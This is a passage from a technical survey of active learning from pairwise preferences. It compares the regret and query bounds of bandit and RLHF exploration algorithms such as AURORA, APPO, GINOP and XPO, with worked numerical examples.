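and the favourite with the probability that remains. Suppose f̂ predicts rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 for three candidates, and γ is 100. The second gets a probability of 1/(3 + 10), or 7.7 per cent, and the third 1/(3 + 30), or 3 per cent. Under this rule, exploring one action loses at most 1/γ of predicted reward per round on average.

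AdaCB has two versions, which adapt γ differently. The first multiplies a standard value of γ by the current share of contexts with more than one candidate, then divides by the square root of that share in the previous epoch. If the share holds steady at one per cent, γ falls to a tenth of the standard value. AdaCB then explores more in the contexts that still have several candidates, but the total loss from exploring stays limited because these are only one context in a hundred. The second version averages the widths, counting the width as 0 in any context with a single candidate. When this average is small enough, the second version sets γ to 0 and picks uniformly among the candidates.

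For the first version, Foster and colleagues prove that the expected regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

min over ε of max{ ε·Δ·T, θ_pol(ε)·A·log N/Δ }.

The first term corresponds to settling for a policy that is wrong in a share ε of contexts, and the second to the cost of finding one. The second version has the bound

min{ √(A·T·log N), θ_val·A·log N/Δ },

where θ_val is the value-function coefficient for errors above Δ/2. AdaCB needs to know neither Δ nor the coefficients.

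With ten actions, a million functions, a gap of 0.1 and a coefficient of 2, the gap-dependent term is about 2,800, ignoring constants. The other term exceeds it after 55,000 rounds and reaches about 12,000 after a million. If the gap is 0.01, the gap-dependent term is 28,000 and stays larger than the other term until about 5.5 million rounds.

Near-ties are common when options are similar, so a gap in every context is a strong assumption. Foster and colleagues also cover the case where the share of contexts with a gap below t is proportional to t, as it was for the log-concave feature differences in the previous section. In that case, if θ_pol stays small, the regret grows like T^(1/3) instead of √T (100 instead of 1,000 when T is a million).

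In tests on more than 500 datasets, AdaCB usually matched or beat earlier algorithms. It accesses the function class only by fitting least-squares regressions, which makes it practical for many models. However, its bounds grow in proportion to the number of actions, so they are useless when there are too many actions to list. Bounds for optimistic algorithms lack this factor but contain the eluder dimension.

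### How the eluder dimension relates to the star number

For functions with values 0 and 1, the eluder dimension is defined almost the same way as the star number. Both require each function fᵢ to differ from a reference function at its own input xᵢ, but the star number requires fᵢ to agree with the reference at all the other inputs, while the eluder dimension requires this only at the earlier ones. The eluder dimension is therefore never smaller than the star number, and it can be infinite when the star number is finite.

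Cut-offs on [0,1] are the standard example, with a star number of 2. Suppose the true label is 0 everywhere below 1, and the inputs arrive in the order 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. After each label of 0, the cut-off could still lie on either side of the next input, so the next label is uncertain. This continues forever, so the eluder dimension is infinite. CAL requests few labels when the inputs are random, but it would request every label in this order.

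Li and colleagues prove that a long eluder sequence can arise only from a star or from a sequence that behaves like the cut-offs above. They call the length of the longest sequence of the second kind the threshold dimension. If M is the larger of the star number and the threshold dimension, the eluder dimension is at least M and at most 4^M.

The upper bound comes from Ramsey theory. The proof represents each input in an eluder sequence as a point and joins every two points with a line. The line between an earlier input xᵢ and a later one xₖ is red if fᵢ agrees with the reference function at xₖ, and blue if it doesn't. Any 4^M points include M whose lines all have the same colour. If the lines are red, each function differs from the reference only at its own input among these M inputs, which is a star. If they are blue, each function differs from the reference at its own input and all later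 ones, as a cut-off does.

| Class | Star number | Threshold dimension | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs on a line | 2 | infinite | infinite |
| At most one input labelled 1, infinitely many inputs | infinite | finite | infinite |
| Linear separators, two or more dimensions | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Parities of d bits | d | d | d |

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the result for classes of policies with two actions. The result doesn't extend directly to real-valued rewards. Li and colleagues construct a class whose eluder dimension can be made arbitrarily large while the natural versions of the other two measures stay at 2 and 1.

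The measure that applies depends on how the contexts arrive. Foster and colleagues prove that if contexts are random, a finite star number for the policies is necessary and sufficient for logarithmic regret under every distribution, in the worst case over the reward functions that induce those policies. If an adversary picks the contexts, a finite eluder dimension for the policies is necessary in the same sense. Sekhari and colleagues allow contexts to arrive in any order, so their guarantees for comparisons use the eluder dimension.

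## Rules for when to ask for a comparison, and what they guarantee

Sekhari and colleagues built an algorithm called AURORA to limit how many comparisons a learner requests. It uses the disagreement-based rule from the previous section, asking for a comparison only if more than one candidate action remains. Its hypotheses are preference functions f(x, a, b), which give the strength of the preference for a over b in context x, on a scale from −1 to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this strength can be the difference r(x, a) − r(x, b). A known function, such as the logistic, converts the strength into the probability of each answer.

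### AURORA, step by step

AURORA uses a regression routine that predicts each answer from the earlier ones. With A actions and T rounds, it does the following in each round.

1. Build the version space. Keep every function whose squared differences from the routine's past predictions, added up over the pairs asked about, total at most β.
2. Collect the candidates, the actions that at least one of these functions ranks first in the current context.
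3. If there is only one candidate, play it as both actions and don't ask.
4. If there are several, compute the width, which is the largest difference between the values that two remaining functions give to the same pair of candidates.
5. Draw two candidates. As long as the widths from earlier queries add up to less than √(AT/β), draw uniformly at random. After that, favour actions with high predicted rewards, using the same kind of weighting as AdaCB.
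6. Ask which of the two is better, and pass the answer to the regression routine.

Suppose three functions are left, and they predict these rewards in the current context:

| Function | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| g | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2 |
| h | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

The candidates are actions 1 and 2. The reward of action 1 minus that of action 2 is 0.3 under f, −0.1 under g and 0.3 under h, so the width is 0.4 and AURORA requests a comparison. Once the answers have ruled out g, it plays action 1 without requesting one, although f and h still assign different rewards.

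The two draws are independent, so AURORA may draw the same action twice. With two candidates and uniform draws, half the queries compare an action with itself and give the learner no information. A practical version would redraw when the two actions match.

### The bounds and where their factors come from

Let D be the eluder dimension at scale Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best action and the next in every context. Sekhari and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

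regret ≤ min{ √(A·T·β), A²·β²·D/Δ },

queries ≤ min{ T, A³·β³·D²/Δ² }.

If more than one candidate remains, some function f′ in the version space ranks an action a′ above the true best action a*. The true function puts a* ahead of a′ by at least Δ, and f′ doesn't put it ahead, so the two functions differ by at least Δ on this pair. By the counting argument behind the eluder dimension, the learner can play pairs with that much disagreement only about βD/Δ² times. But it draws its pair at random, and its chance of drawing the disputed one may be only 1/A². The first phase therefore makes at most about A²βD/Δ² queries, and their widths add up to at most about A²βD/Δ.

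AURORA stays in its first phase if that sum stays below √(AT/β), which happens when T is larger than about A³β³D²/Δ². In a shorter run, T is at most about that value, and the number of queries can't exceed T. The theorem's query bound covers both cases with one expression, but it is loose for long runs, where the same lemmas give the smaller bound A²βD/Δ².

With ten actions, a gap of 0.1 and an eluder dimension of 5, A³D²/Δ² is 2.5 million, so the query bound improves on "ask every time" only after 2.5 million × β³ rounds. With β = 10, that is 2.5 billion rounds. But for the logistic curve and a 95 per cent guarantee, the proof uses a β above 4,000 even before counting the size of the function class, so the threshold is above 10¹⁷ rounds. The smaller bound for long runs is 50,000 × β queries, or 500,000 with β = 10.

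Sekhari and colleagues also prove lower bounds. For every algorithm, there is a problem on which the regret is at least of order √(AT). An algorithm that guarantees regret of this order on every problem must also, on some problem with gap Δ = √(A/T), have regret of order A/Δ and make on the order of A/Δ² queries. Since A/Δ² equals T on that problem, the algorithm must query in a constant fraction of the rounds. With A = 10 and Δ = 0.1, T is 1,000. The upper bounds therefore depend on Δ in the right way, but the upper bound on queries exceeds the lower bound by a factor of A²β³D², which is 2,500 × β³ in the example. Sekhari and colleagues attribute some of the dependence on A to each query needing two actions, so that the learner in effect chooses among A² pairs.

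The same paper extends AURORA to tasks with H steps by running one copy for each step. The expert compares two actions by the reward that would follow if the expert took over afterwards. Both bounds grow by a factor of H. The learner can outperform the expert, because the action that wins these comparisons may be better than the one the expert would have taken.

### What AURORA assumes

The true preference function must be in the class. If it isn't, AURORA can fail the way CAL does, by keeping only one wrong candidate and making no more queries. Every function in the class must also be transitive, which rules out cycles like the earlier one among the three raters. The regression routine must predict nearly as well as the best function in the class on any sequence of queries. The learner needs T in advance to set the threshold in step 5, but it doesn't need Δ.

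A gap in every context is the hardest condition to meet. Without it, let T_ε be the number of rounds whose context has a gap of at most ε. The query bound then becomes

min{ T, min over ε of ( T_ε²·β/A + A³·β³·D²/ε² ) }.

A small share of near-ties is enough to make this bound useless. In the ten-action example, with β = 1, ε = 0.1 and a run of 100 million rounds, the bound is below T only if at most about 31,000 contexts, or 0.03 per cent, have a gap of 0.1 or less.

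A smaller ε doesn't always help. Suppose the share of contexts with a gap below ε is itself ε, so that T_ε = εT. The product of the two terms is then A²β⁴D²T² for every ε, so at least one term is always Aβ²DT or more, which is 50T when A = 10, D = 5 and β = 1. Near-ties were about this common in the earlier example of linear rewards with log-concave feature differences. The theorem guarantees a saving in queries only if the share of near-ties shrinks faster than in proportion to ε.

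### Asking where the features are unfamiliar

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) uses a simpler rule for rewards that are linear in d known features. Let z be the difference between the features of two actions, as before. The learner starts with a matrix Σ equal to a small multiple of the identity and adds zzᵀ to Σ for every comparison it asks for. The uncertainty of a new pair is √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z).

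Suppose there are two features, Σ started as the identity, and the learner has asked 99 times about pairs that differ by 1 in the first feature only. Another such pair has an uncertainty of 1/√100 = 0.1, while a pair that differs by 1 in the second feature only has an uncertainty of 1. With a threshold of 0.2, the learner would ask about the second pair but not the first.

Each round of the algorithm, called APPO, goes as follows.

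1. Fit the weights to the answers so far by logistic regression.
2. Draw one action uniformly at random as an opponent.
3. For every action, estimate its lead over the opponent and add a bonus proportional to the uncertainty. Choose the action with the highest total.
4. If the uncertainty of the chosen pair is at most a threshold Γ, play it without asking.
5. Otherwise draw a new first action from the current policy, ask for the comparison, and shift the policy towards actions with high estimates.

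In rounds without a question, the first action is always the best. The bonus, b, makes each estimated lead at least as large as the true lead, and at most 2b larger. The first action has the highest estimate, so its true lead is at most 2b below the best action's. Ji and colleagues set Γ low enough that 2b is less than Δ. Every other action falls short of the best by at least Δ, so the first action must be the best.

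The resulting bounds are of order d²/Δ for regret and d²/Δ² for queries. Neither includes a factor for the number of actions or grows with T. For d = 5 and Δ = 0.1, d²/Δ² is 2,500. Ji and colleagues present this as an improvement on AURORA by a factor of A³. They leave out AURORA's β³, which would make the improvement larger, but they also leave out a factor of κ² in their own bound. The constant κ is one over the smallest slope of the logistic curve. If rewards differ by at most 1, κ² is about 26 and the query bound rises to 65,000. If rewards range from −5 to 5, the bound rises to about 1.2 trillion.

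The two methods define regret differently. Ji and colleagues count only the first action's shortfall, arguing that users will take the response they prefer, while AURORA's regret counts both actions. By AURORA's measure, APPO's regret would keep growing indefinitely, because its second action is random in every round. With ten actions and a gap of 0.1, that second action adds at least 0.09 to the regret per round on average.

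APPO also needs to know Δ to set its threshold. If the true gap is 0.1 and the user assumes 0.2, the learner may stop asking too early and keep playing the second-best action. If the user assumes 0.05, the query bound is four times as high. Ji and colleagues suggest trying a range of values.

APPO's rule is much easier to compute than AURORA's, which requires searching the version space to find every action that some function ranks first. But like the optimistic learner in the previous section, APPO may request comparisons even when every remaining function ranks the same action first.

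### Buying a fixed number of comparisons

A team that trains a model on comparisons often has a budget of T questions and cares only about the final policy. It may also choose the contexts, whereas AURORA and APPO must use whatever contexts arrive. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm for this task, APO, which assumes linear rewards and the Bradley–Terry model.

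1. Fit the weights to the answers so far.
2. Compute the uncertainty of every pair of actions in every context, and ask about the pair with the highest.
3. After T answers, average the weights from all the rounds, and in each context choose the action with the highest reward under the average.

The uncertainty has the same form as APPO's, except that each past comparison counts in proportion to the slope of the logistic curve at its estimated reward difference. The slope is 0.25 at a difference of 0 and about 0.007 at a difference of 5.

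Das and colleagues prove that in the worst context the chosen action falls short of the best one by at most an amount of order

d·√(κ/T),

times a factor that depends on the range of the rewards. With d = 5, getting this down to 0.1 takes about 13,000 comparisons if reward differences are at most 1, and 55 million if rewards range over ±5, leaving out constants and that factor. APO's rule helps to explain the dependence on κ. It asks where the reward difference is uncertain, even if the better action is obvious. When the estimated difference is 10, an answer reduces the uncertainty so little that APO can keep returning to the same pair.

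According to the paper's abstract, choosing prompts uniformly at random "leads to a policy that suffers a constant sub-optimality". The proof uses N contexts with two actions each. The feature difference between the actions is z = (1, 0) in N − 1 of the contexts and (−1/2, √3/2) in the other. The true weights make the first action better by ln(N − 1) in every context.

Suppose there are 10,000 contexts and the learner asks about 100 of them at random. With probability at least 98 per cent, it misses the odd context and every answer favours the first action. The best fit then puts all the weight on the first feature. In the odd context, this fit favours the second action, which is worse by 9.2.

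The proof is correct, but it supports a narrower claim than the abstract makes. It applies only when there are far fewer comparisons than contexts, and Das and colleagues call the case with more comparisons than contexts trivial. After about 30,000 random draws, the learner would have a 95 per cent chance of having seen the odd context. The loss is also large only because it is measured on the worst context, and its average over all 10,000 contexts is less than 0.001. The worst-case measure makes sense if a bad action in a rare context could do serious harm, but the example gives no reason to avoid random prompts if the goal is good average performance.

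### Planning the questions in advance

Optimal design, an older branch of statistics, chooses all the questions before any answer arrives. For linear models, a G-optimal design gives each pair z a share q(z) of the budget so as to minimize the uncertainty of the worst pair. With V equal to the sum of q(z)·zzᵀ over all pairs, it minimizes

the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z.

By a classical theorem, this minimum is d however many pairs there are, provided that the pairs span all d dimensions. After T comparisons, the squared uncertainty is therefore at most about d/T for every pair.

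The example with the odd context has only two distinct feature differences, and the G-optimal design gives each half the budget. It assigns 50 of the 100 comparisons to the odd context without using any answers. Covering the features is therefore enough to solve this problem, and APO's adaptive choice isn't needed. The version of APO that Das and colleagues recommend for practice doesn't weight past comparisons by slope. If the features are fixed, the order of its questions doesn't depend on the answers, so the team could send out the whole list at once.

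Each answer to a comparison gives at least 1/κ units of information, so the standard error of an estimated reward difference is at most about √(κd/T). For d = 5 and 10,000 comparisons, this bound is 0.05 if reward differences are at most 1, and 3.3 if rewards range over ±5. A better design would favour pairs with a high slope, but the slopes depend on the unknown weights, which is a reason to work in two stages, as Chaudhuri and colleagues do. Sekhari and colleagues mention 2023 work by Zhan and others that applies experimental design to comparisons, mostly with linear rewards, and separates gathering the options from asking people about them.

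A G-optimal design treats all contexts as equally important. Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li (2026), in *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, instead aim for a policy that does well on average over a known distribution of contexts. The learner can choose which contexts to study but not which ones it will face later, much as doctors can recruit patients with rare conditions for a trial but must later treat whoever comes in. The feedback is a direct, noisy reward for one action.

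Let C be T times the average over contexts of the highest squared uncertainty of any action. Brunskill and colleagues prove that if contexts arrive at random, C is at least d on average, whichever actions the learner tries. If the learner can also choose contexts, C can be as low as a constant. Their algorithm uses convex optimization to find a nearly optimal mix of contexts and actions, samples from that mix, and fits the rewards by regression. The average loss of the final policy is of order √(C·d/T), which ranges from √(d/T) in the best case to d/√T in the worst, where choosing contexts doesn't improve the rate. With d = 100, the best case reduces the loss by a factor of 10 for the same T, or T by a factor of 100 for the same loss, compared with the worst case.

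Large savings occur when a few contexts are unusually informative. Suppose 99.9 per cent of contexts have a feature vector of length 0.1 and the rest have one of length 1, with both kinds spread evenly over 100 directions. Random sampling gives C = 100. Sampling only the rare contexts gives C ≈ 1.1, because a feature vector ten times as long makes the signal ten times as strong while the noise stays the same.

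Comparisons would weaken this effect. Suppose two options differ in reward by 0.5 in a common context, and in a rare context their feature difference has the same direction but is ten times as long, so the reward difference is 5. With direct rewards, an observation from the rare context gives 100 times as much information as one from the common context. With comparisons, the slope of the logistic curve falls from 0.235 to 0.0066, so an answer gives only about 2.8 times as much. The result for linear bandits therefore doesn't carry over directly to preferences, although the advice to look for informative contexts still applies.

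### The curvature constant κ

If rewards range from −S to S, the largest possible difference is 2S, and

κ = e^(2S) + 2 + e^(−2S).

This gives κ of about 5 for S = 0.5, 150 for S = 2.5 and 22,000 for S = 5. Earlier regret bounds for linear rewards are of order κ·d·√T. With S = 5, d = 5 and a million rounds, that is 110 million, more than the 10 million a learner would lose by playing the worst action every time.

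κ describes the least informative comparison, and a good learner shouldn't make many of those. When both actions in a pair are close to the best, their rewards are close to each other. The comparison is then nearly a tie, which is the most informative kind. Two papers from September 2026 use this fact to remove κ from the main term of the regret, for general classes of reward functions.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues study problems without contexts. Their algorithm, GINOP, fits a reward function f̂ by maximum likelihood and keeps all functions whose likelihood is close to the best. In each round, it plays the pair (a, b) with the highest value of

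f̂(a) + f̂(b) + w(a, b),

where w(a, b) is the width, the largest disagreement among the remaining functions about the reward difference between a and b. Suppose the estimates for three actions are 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5, and the widths are 0.6 for actions 1 and 2, 1.5 for 1 and 3, and 1.4 for 2 and 3. The scores of these pairs are 4.4, 4.0 and 3.7, and action 1 paired with itself scores 4.0. GINOP plays 1 against 2. When that width has fallen below 0.2 and the width for 1 and 3 below 1.5, it plays action 1 against itself.

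Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, allow contexts, which may vary from round to round. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, first picks the action a with the highest estimated reward. It then picks an opponent b and a plausible reward function r together, so as to maximize

f̂(b) + 2·[(f̂(a) − f̂(b)) − (r(a) − r(b))].

The first term favours opponents that seem good, and the second those whose distance from a is uncertain. With the coefficients, Zhang and colleagues can bound the combined shortfall of both actions by errors in predicting the reward difference for the pair played. If these errors are small, both actions are good, so the comparison is close and informative. The bound for rounds with large errors may depend on κ, but the number of such rounds grows only logarithmically with T.

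By this argument, the opponent's quality matters even if only the first action counts. When the opponent is much worse than the first action, the answer is predictable and hardly improves the estimates. APPO's random opponents have this weakness.

The table gives the bounds for linear rewards, leaving out logarithms and most constants. The last column shows how large the part of the bound containing κ is after a million rounds, for d = 5 and rewards between −5 and 5.

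| Method | Order of regret | Part with κ |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier linear methods | κ·d·√T | 110 million |
| GINOP | 2d·√T + κ·d³ | 2.8 million |
| SI-CDB | d·√(S·T) + κ²·d²·S² | 300 billion |

In this example, GINOP's bound becomes smaller than the earlier ones after fewer than 1,000 rounds and falls below the largest possible loss after about 280,000. SI-CDB's bound takes about 15 billion rounds to fall below the largest possible loss, so only its main term is "saturation-insensitive". GINOP's regret averages the shortfalls of the two actions, while SI-CDB's adds them, but this factor of two hardly matters here.

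Both algorithms ask for a comparison in every round, so neither tries to save them. But GINOP's proof implies a limit on the number of useful questions. The learner can skip comparisons of an action with itself, since the answer is a coin toss. If the best action leads by Δ, any pair of different actions has an average shortfall of at least Δ/2. Ben Yahmed and colleagues show that a pair's width is at least its average shortfall, and that the squared widths sum to at most about κd³ over the whole run. GINOP therefore plays at most about 4κd³/Δ² pairs of different actions. With d = 5 and Δ = 0.1, this is about 250,000 questions if reward differences are at most 1, and 1.1 billion if rewards range over ±5. Unlike APPO, GINOP doesn't need to know Δ, but this argument doesn't cover contexts.

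### Are comparisons as good as direct rewards?

Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is "as statistically efficient as learning from direct reward observations". For linear rewards, the main term in GINOP's bound is of order d√T, as are the best bounds for direct rewards and a lower bound for comparisons. The claim is correct about growth rates in very long runs.

Suppose a learner wants to estimate the reward difference between two actions. With n comparisons, the variance of the estimate is about 1/(n × slope), which is 4/n at a tie. With n direct rewards, split evenly between the actions and each with noise variance s², the variance is 4s²/n. At a tie, one comparison is therefore worth one direct reward with s = 1. The table shows how many comparisons match such a reward at larger differences.

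| Difference in reward | Better option wins | One over the slope | Comparisons per direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 38 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 5,500 |

The poor exchange rate in the lower rows matters for estimating rewards over their whole range, but much less for choosing the best action.

The claim is also weaker for runs of realistic length. With d = 5 and rewards between −5 and 5, the main term in GINOP's regret bound exceeds the term with κ only after about 76 billion rounds. After a million rounds, the main term is 10,000 and the κ term is 2.8 million. The corresponding bound for direct rewards has no κ term. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a learner with comparisons must lose that much more. In simulations of 2,000 rounds with 30 actions, GINOP had lower regret than earlier methods for linear rewards,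 but all the methods learned from comparisons, so the simulations don't test the claim about direct rewards.

The answer also depends on how noisy the direct rewards would be. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the noise in a comparison, but the noise in a direct reward can vary. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on the same scale, one direct reward gives as much information as 100 comparisons, even at a tie. If people rate so inconsistently that the standard deviation is 3, one comparison at a tie gives as much information as nine ratings.

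## Very large action spaces: when the options cannot be listed

Most of the examples so far had ten actions or fewer. When a language model answers a question, every possible response is an action. Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token responses is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹.

Any bound with a factor of A is then vacuous. AdaCB's regret bound of √(A·T·log N) drops below T only after A·log N rounds, more than 10⁴⁶⁹, and AURORA's query bound contains A³. Most of these responses are gibberish, but even with just two sensible tokens at each position, 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ responses would remain.

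### One good response among N

No algorithm can remove the dependence on A without further assumptions. Suppose one of N responses has reward 1, the others have reward 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. A learner asks for n comparisons and may choose each pair based on the earlier answers.

1. When both responses in a pair are bad, the answer is a fair coin toss. The odds are the same wherever the good response is, so the answer contains no information about its location.
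2. Until the good response turns up in a pair, the learner is therefore choosing pairs on the basis of coin tosses alone. For any given sequence of tosses, its n pairs cover a fixed set of at most 2n responses.
3. The good response is in that set with probability at most 2n/N.
4. If it isn't, the learner has to guess among the rest, which adds at most 1/N to its chance of success.

So the learner identifies the good response with probability at most

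(2n + 1)/N.

With a million responses, a learner needs at least 250,000 comparisons for an even chance of success. The argument is nearly the same as for finding one positive point among n, but comparisons make the search harder. In the earlier problem, a label of 1 ends the search as soon as the learner reaches the positive point. Here the good response wins only 73 per cent of its comparisons, and about one response among a million tied ones wins its first 20 by luck.

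Every way around this result drops one of its conditions. Features can link the rewards of different responses, a smoothed benchmark sets a lower standard than the best response, and a base model gives the learner some idea of which responses to try.

### Shared features and the search they require

If rewards are linear in d features, a few comparisons provide information about every response. This is why APPO's query bound of d²/Δ² has no factor of A.

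Zhu develops algorithms for contextual bandits with linear structure whose regret and running time don't depend on the number of actions, and tests them on datasets with millions of actions. One of them, SpannerGreedy, is named after the barycentric spanner, a set of d actions whose features can be combined, with coefficients between −1 and 1, to give the features of any other action. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a spanner for a set that also contains (0.6, 0.8). If the learner knows the rewards of these two actions to within 0.01, it knows the reward of every other action to within 0.02. With d features, the error grows by a factor of at most d, however many actions there are.

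Features reduce the number of comparisons but not the computation, because the learner still needs a fast way to find the action with the highest reward under given weights. A computer can go through a catalogue of three million products, but not 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹ responses. In GINOP, Ben Yahmed and colleagues choose both actions together by maximizing a score over all pairs, which requires an even larger search. A shortlist of 1,000 responses has 499,500 pairs, and the full set has about 3 × 10⁹³⁹.

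Features also do not always reduce the number of comparisons. With the ReLU neurons described earlier, one item can have a higher value than all the others, which are tied. In an example by Zhu with 100 features, the best item can be better by 0.2 than about 8 × 10¹⁹ others. Even if every query returned an item's exact value, a learner limited to these items would have to try about half of them to have an even chance of finding the best one. Zhu states the result for classification, but the same argument applies to choosing the best item.

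### Smoothed regret

When the actions have no useful structure, Zhu compares the learner with the best policy that spreads its probability across actions, instead of with the best action. This measure is called smoothed regret. It uses a base distribution μ over the actions and a number h between 0 and 1, and allows only policies that give each action at most 1/h times its probability under μ. With h = 0.001, the best such policy plays the top 0.1 per cent of actions, as measured by μ.

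The learner can compete with this policy by sampling. If it draws 3,000 actions from μ, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one is in the top 0.1 per cent, and such an action is as good on average as the benchmark. The learner then has a bandit problem with 3,000 actions, or 3/h in general, even if the full set is infinite.

But the benchmark can be very weak. Suppose one response in a million has reward 1, the rest have reward 0, and μ is uniform. With h = 0.001, a policy may give the good response a probability of at most 0.001, so the benchmark's average reward is 0.001. A learner that never finds the good response falls only 0.001 short of it. Setting h to one in a million would make the benchmark meaningful, but the learner would need three million samples.

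Smoothed regret is more useful when good actions are common. Zhu uses it to derive guarantees on ordinary regret for problems with many equally good actions and for continuous action spaces where similar actions have similar rewards.

### Coverage by a base model

A language model before preference training is a natural choice for μ. The learner then composes its own queries, but they are readable because they come from the model. If this base model gives a good response with probability 1/1,000, it takes 1,000 samples on average to get one, and 2,995 samples for a 95 per cent chance of getting one, however many responses are possible.

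Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure coverage by comparing the base model π_ref with a target policy π*. The target maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_ref, a common penalty that keeps the trained model close to the base model. The solution is

π*(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

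The coverage coefficient C is the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over all responses y, so a low C means good coverage. The table gives C for the case where one response has reward 1 and all others have reward 0.

| Base model's probability of the good response | β | Target policy's probability | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 96% | 960 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 2% | 22,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.05 | 99.8% | 998,000 |

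If the largest reward is R, C can't exceed exp(R/β), which is about 22,000 for R = 1 and β = 0.1. The penalty therefore limits C in the same way that h limits the smoothed benchmark, and it has a similar weakness. In the second row, even the target policy gives the good response only 2 per cent of the time, so a learner can match it and still be of little use.

### The cost of generating and the cost of asking

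Generating a response usually costs much less than asking a person to judge it. Suppose a response costs one cent and a comparison costs one dollar. Generating 3,000 responses costs $30 and comparing them in 1,500 pairs costs $1,500, for a total of $1,530. If the learner can predict most of the answers and asks about only 50 pairs, the total falls to $80. A method that needs many samples can therefore still be cheap if it needs few comparisons.

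Standard training methods don't make use of this difference. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model π on comparisons without a separate reward function. It treats

β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

as the reward of response y, up to a constant V that is the same for all responses to a prompt. In the online version, the current model generates two responses, a person or another model picks the better one, and the model is trained again on all the answers. The learner asks about whatever the model happens to produce.

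Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can fail with only two responses. Response a has reward 1 and response b has reward 1/2, but the base model gives a with probability exp(−1/(8β)), which is about one in 270,000 for β = 0.01. If both samples are b, the answer contains no information and the model does not change. After 134,000 rounds, there is still a 37 per cent chance that a has never appeared. A learner that deliberately compared a with b would need about 100 answers to identify the better one with 95 per cent probability.

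### Exploratory Preference Optimization

The algorithm that Xie and colleagues propose, XPO, adds one term to online DPO. In each round it does the following.

1. Draw one response from the current model and one from the base model.
2. Ask which is better.
3. Train the model to minimize the usual DPO loss plus α times the sum of the log-probabilities that it gives to the base-model responses drawn so far.

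The extra term moves probability away from what the base model tends to produce, and it is also a form of optimism. By the DPO formula, the constant V equals r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is the reward, after the penalty, that the model predicts is achievable on the prompt. If r(y) is held fixed, lowering π(y) raises V. With β = 0.1, halving π(y) raises V by about 0.07. Among models that fit the answers about equally well, XPO therefore favors those that predict higher achievable rewards, without computing a confidence set.

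The number of rounds that XPO needs to come within ε of the target is of order

C_best · log|Π| / ε²,

times a factor that depends on the range of the rewards. Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class. C_best, which Xie and colleagues call coverability, is the coverage that the best possible sampling distribution would give for all these policies. In the example with two responses, sampling each half the time gives C_best = 2, even though the base model almost never produces a.

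This doesn't contradict the lower bound for one good response among N. If, for each of the N responses, the class contains a policy that nearly always gives it, C_best is about N, because no distribution can give every response a probability above 1/N. XPO removes the dependence on the base model, but it still needs some structure in the class of policies. The factor for the reward range can also be very large, because it includes e^(4R), which is about 55 for R = 1 and 490 million for R = 5.

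The added term also makes the training objective non-convex, even for linear features, so the theorem assumes an exact minimum that nobody knows how to find efficiently. A small trial with a version of Llama 3 8B provides little evidence about the theorem. Three rounds of XPO scored 29.4 on the AlpacaEval chat benchmark and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for DPO without the extra term, but Xie and colleagues caution that results can vary by three to four points between runs. A preference model judged each pair of responses, and both responses came from the current model, which Xie and colleagues warn can prevent exploration.

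### What the base model has to contain

For linear rewards, XPO needs on the order of d²/ε² pieces of feedback regardless of the base model's coverage. Foster and colleagues show that coverage still limits the number of responses a learner has to generate. Their learner can reach responses only by sampling. It may sample from the base model or from any model of the form

π_w(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(w·φ(y)/β).

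They prove that, in the worst case, such a learner either needs feedback on at least an eighth of all possible responses, or has to generate at least on the order of

min{ C, exp(1/(2β)), exp(β²d/2) }

responses when rewards differ by at most 1. With β = 0.05 and 8,000 features, this is the smaller of C and about 22,000.

The proof uses a case where only one response is good and the base model rarely gives it. The learner can find this response by sampling from the base model, which takes about C samples, or by guessing weights w that make it likely. Only weights pointing almost exactly in the right direction work, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d.

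Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that generates many responses but asks for little feedback.

1. For each prompt, draw pairs of responses from the base model and compute each pair's uncertainty √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), as APPO does. Ask for feedback on the first pair whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, update Σ, and go to the next prompt.
2. Fit the rewards to all the feedback so far.
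3. Draw more responses from the base model and keep each with a probability proportional to exp(estimated reward/β), treating the estimate as zero where the uncertainty is above the threshold. Ask for feedback on the response that survives, paired with a fresh one from the base model, and return to step 2.

With β = 0.1, a response with an estimated reward of 0.8 is e³ ≈ 20 times as likely to survive step 3 as one with 0.5. The limit on how many pairs can exceed the threshold in step 1 depends on d but not on how many pairs the learner draws. Drawing more pairs therefore improves coverage without requiring more feedback. The feedback in the theorem is a numerical reward for each response, but Foster and colleagues note that the method extends to comparisons.

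Leaving out constants and logarithms, SpannerSampling needs

R²·d² / (β·min{ε, β}) pieces of feedback

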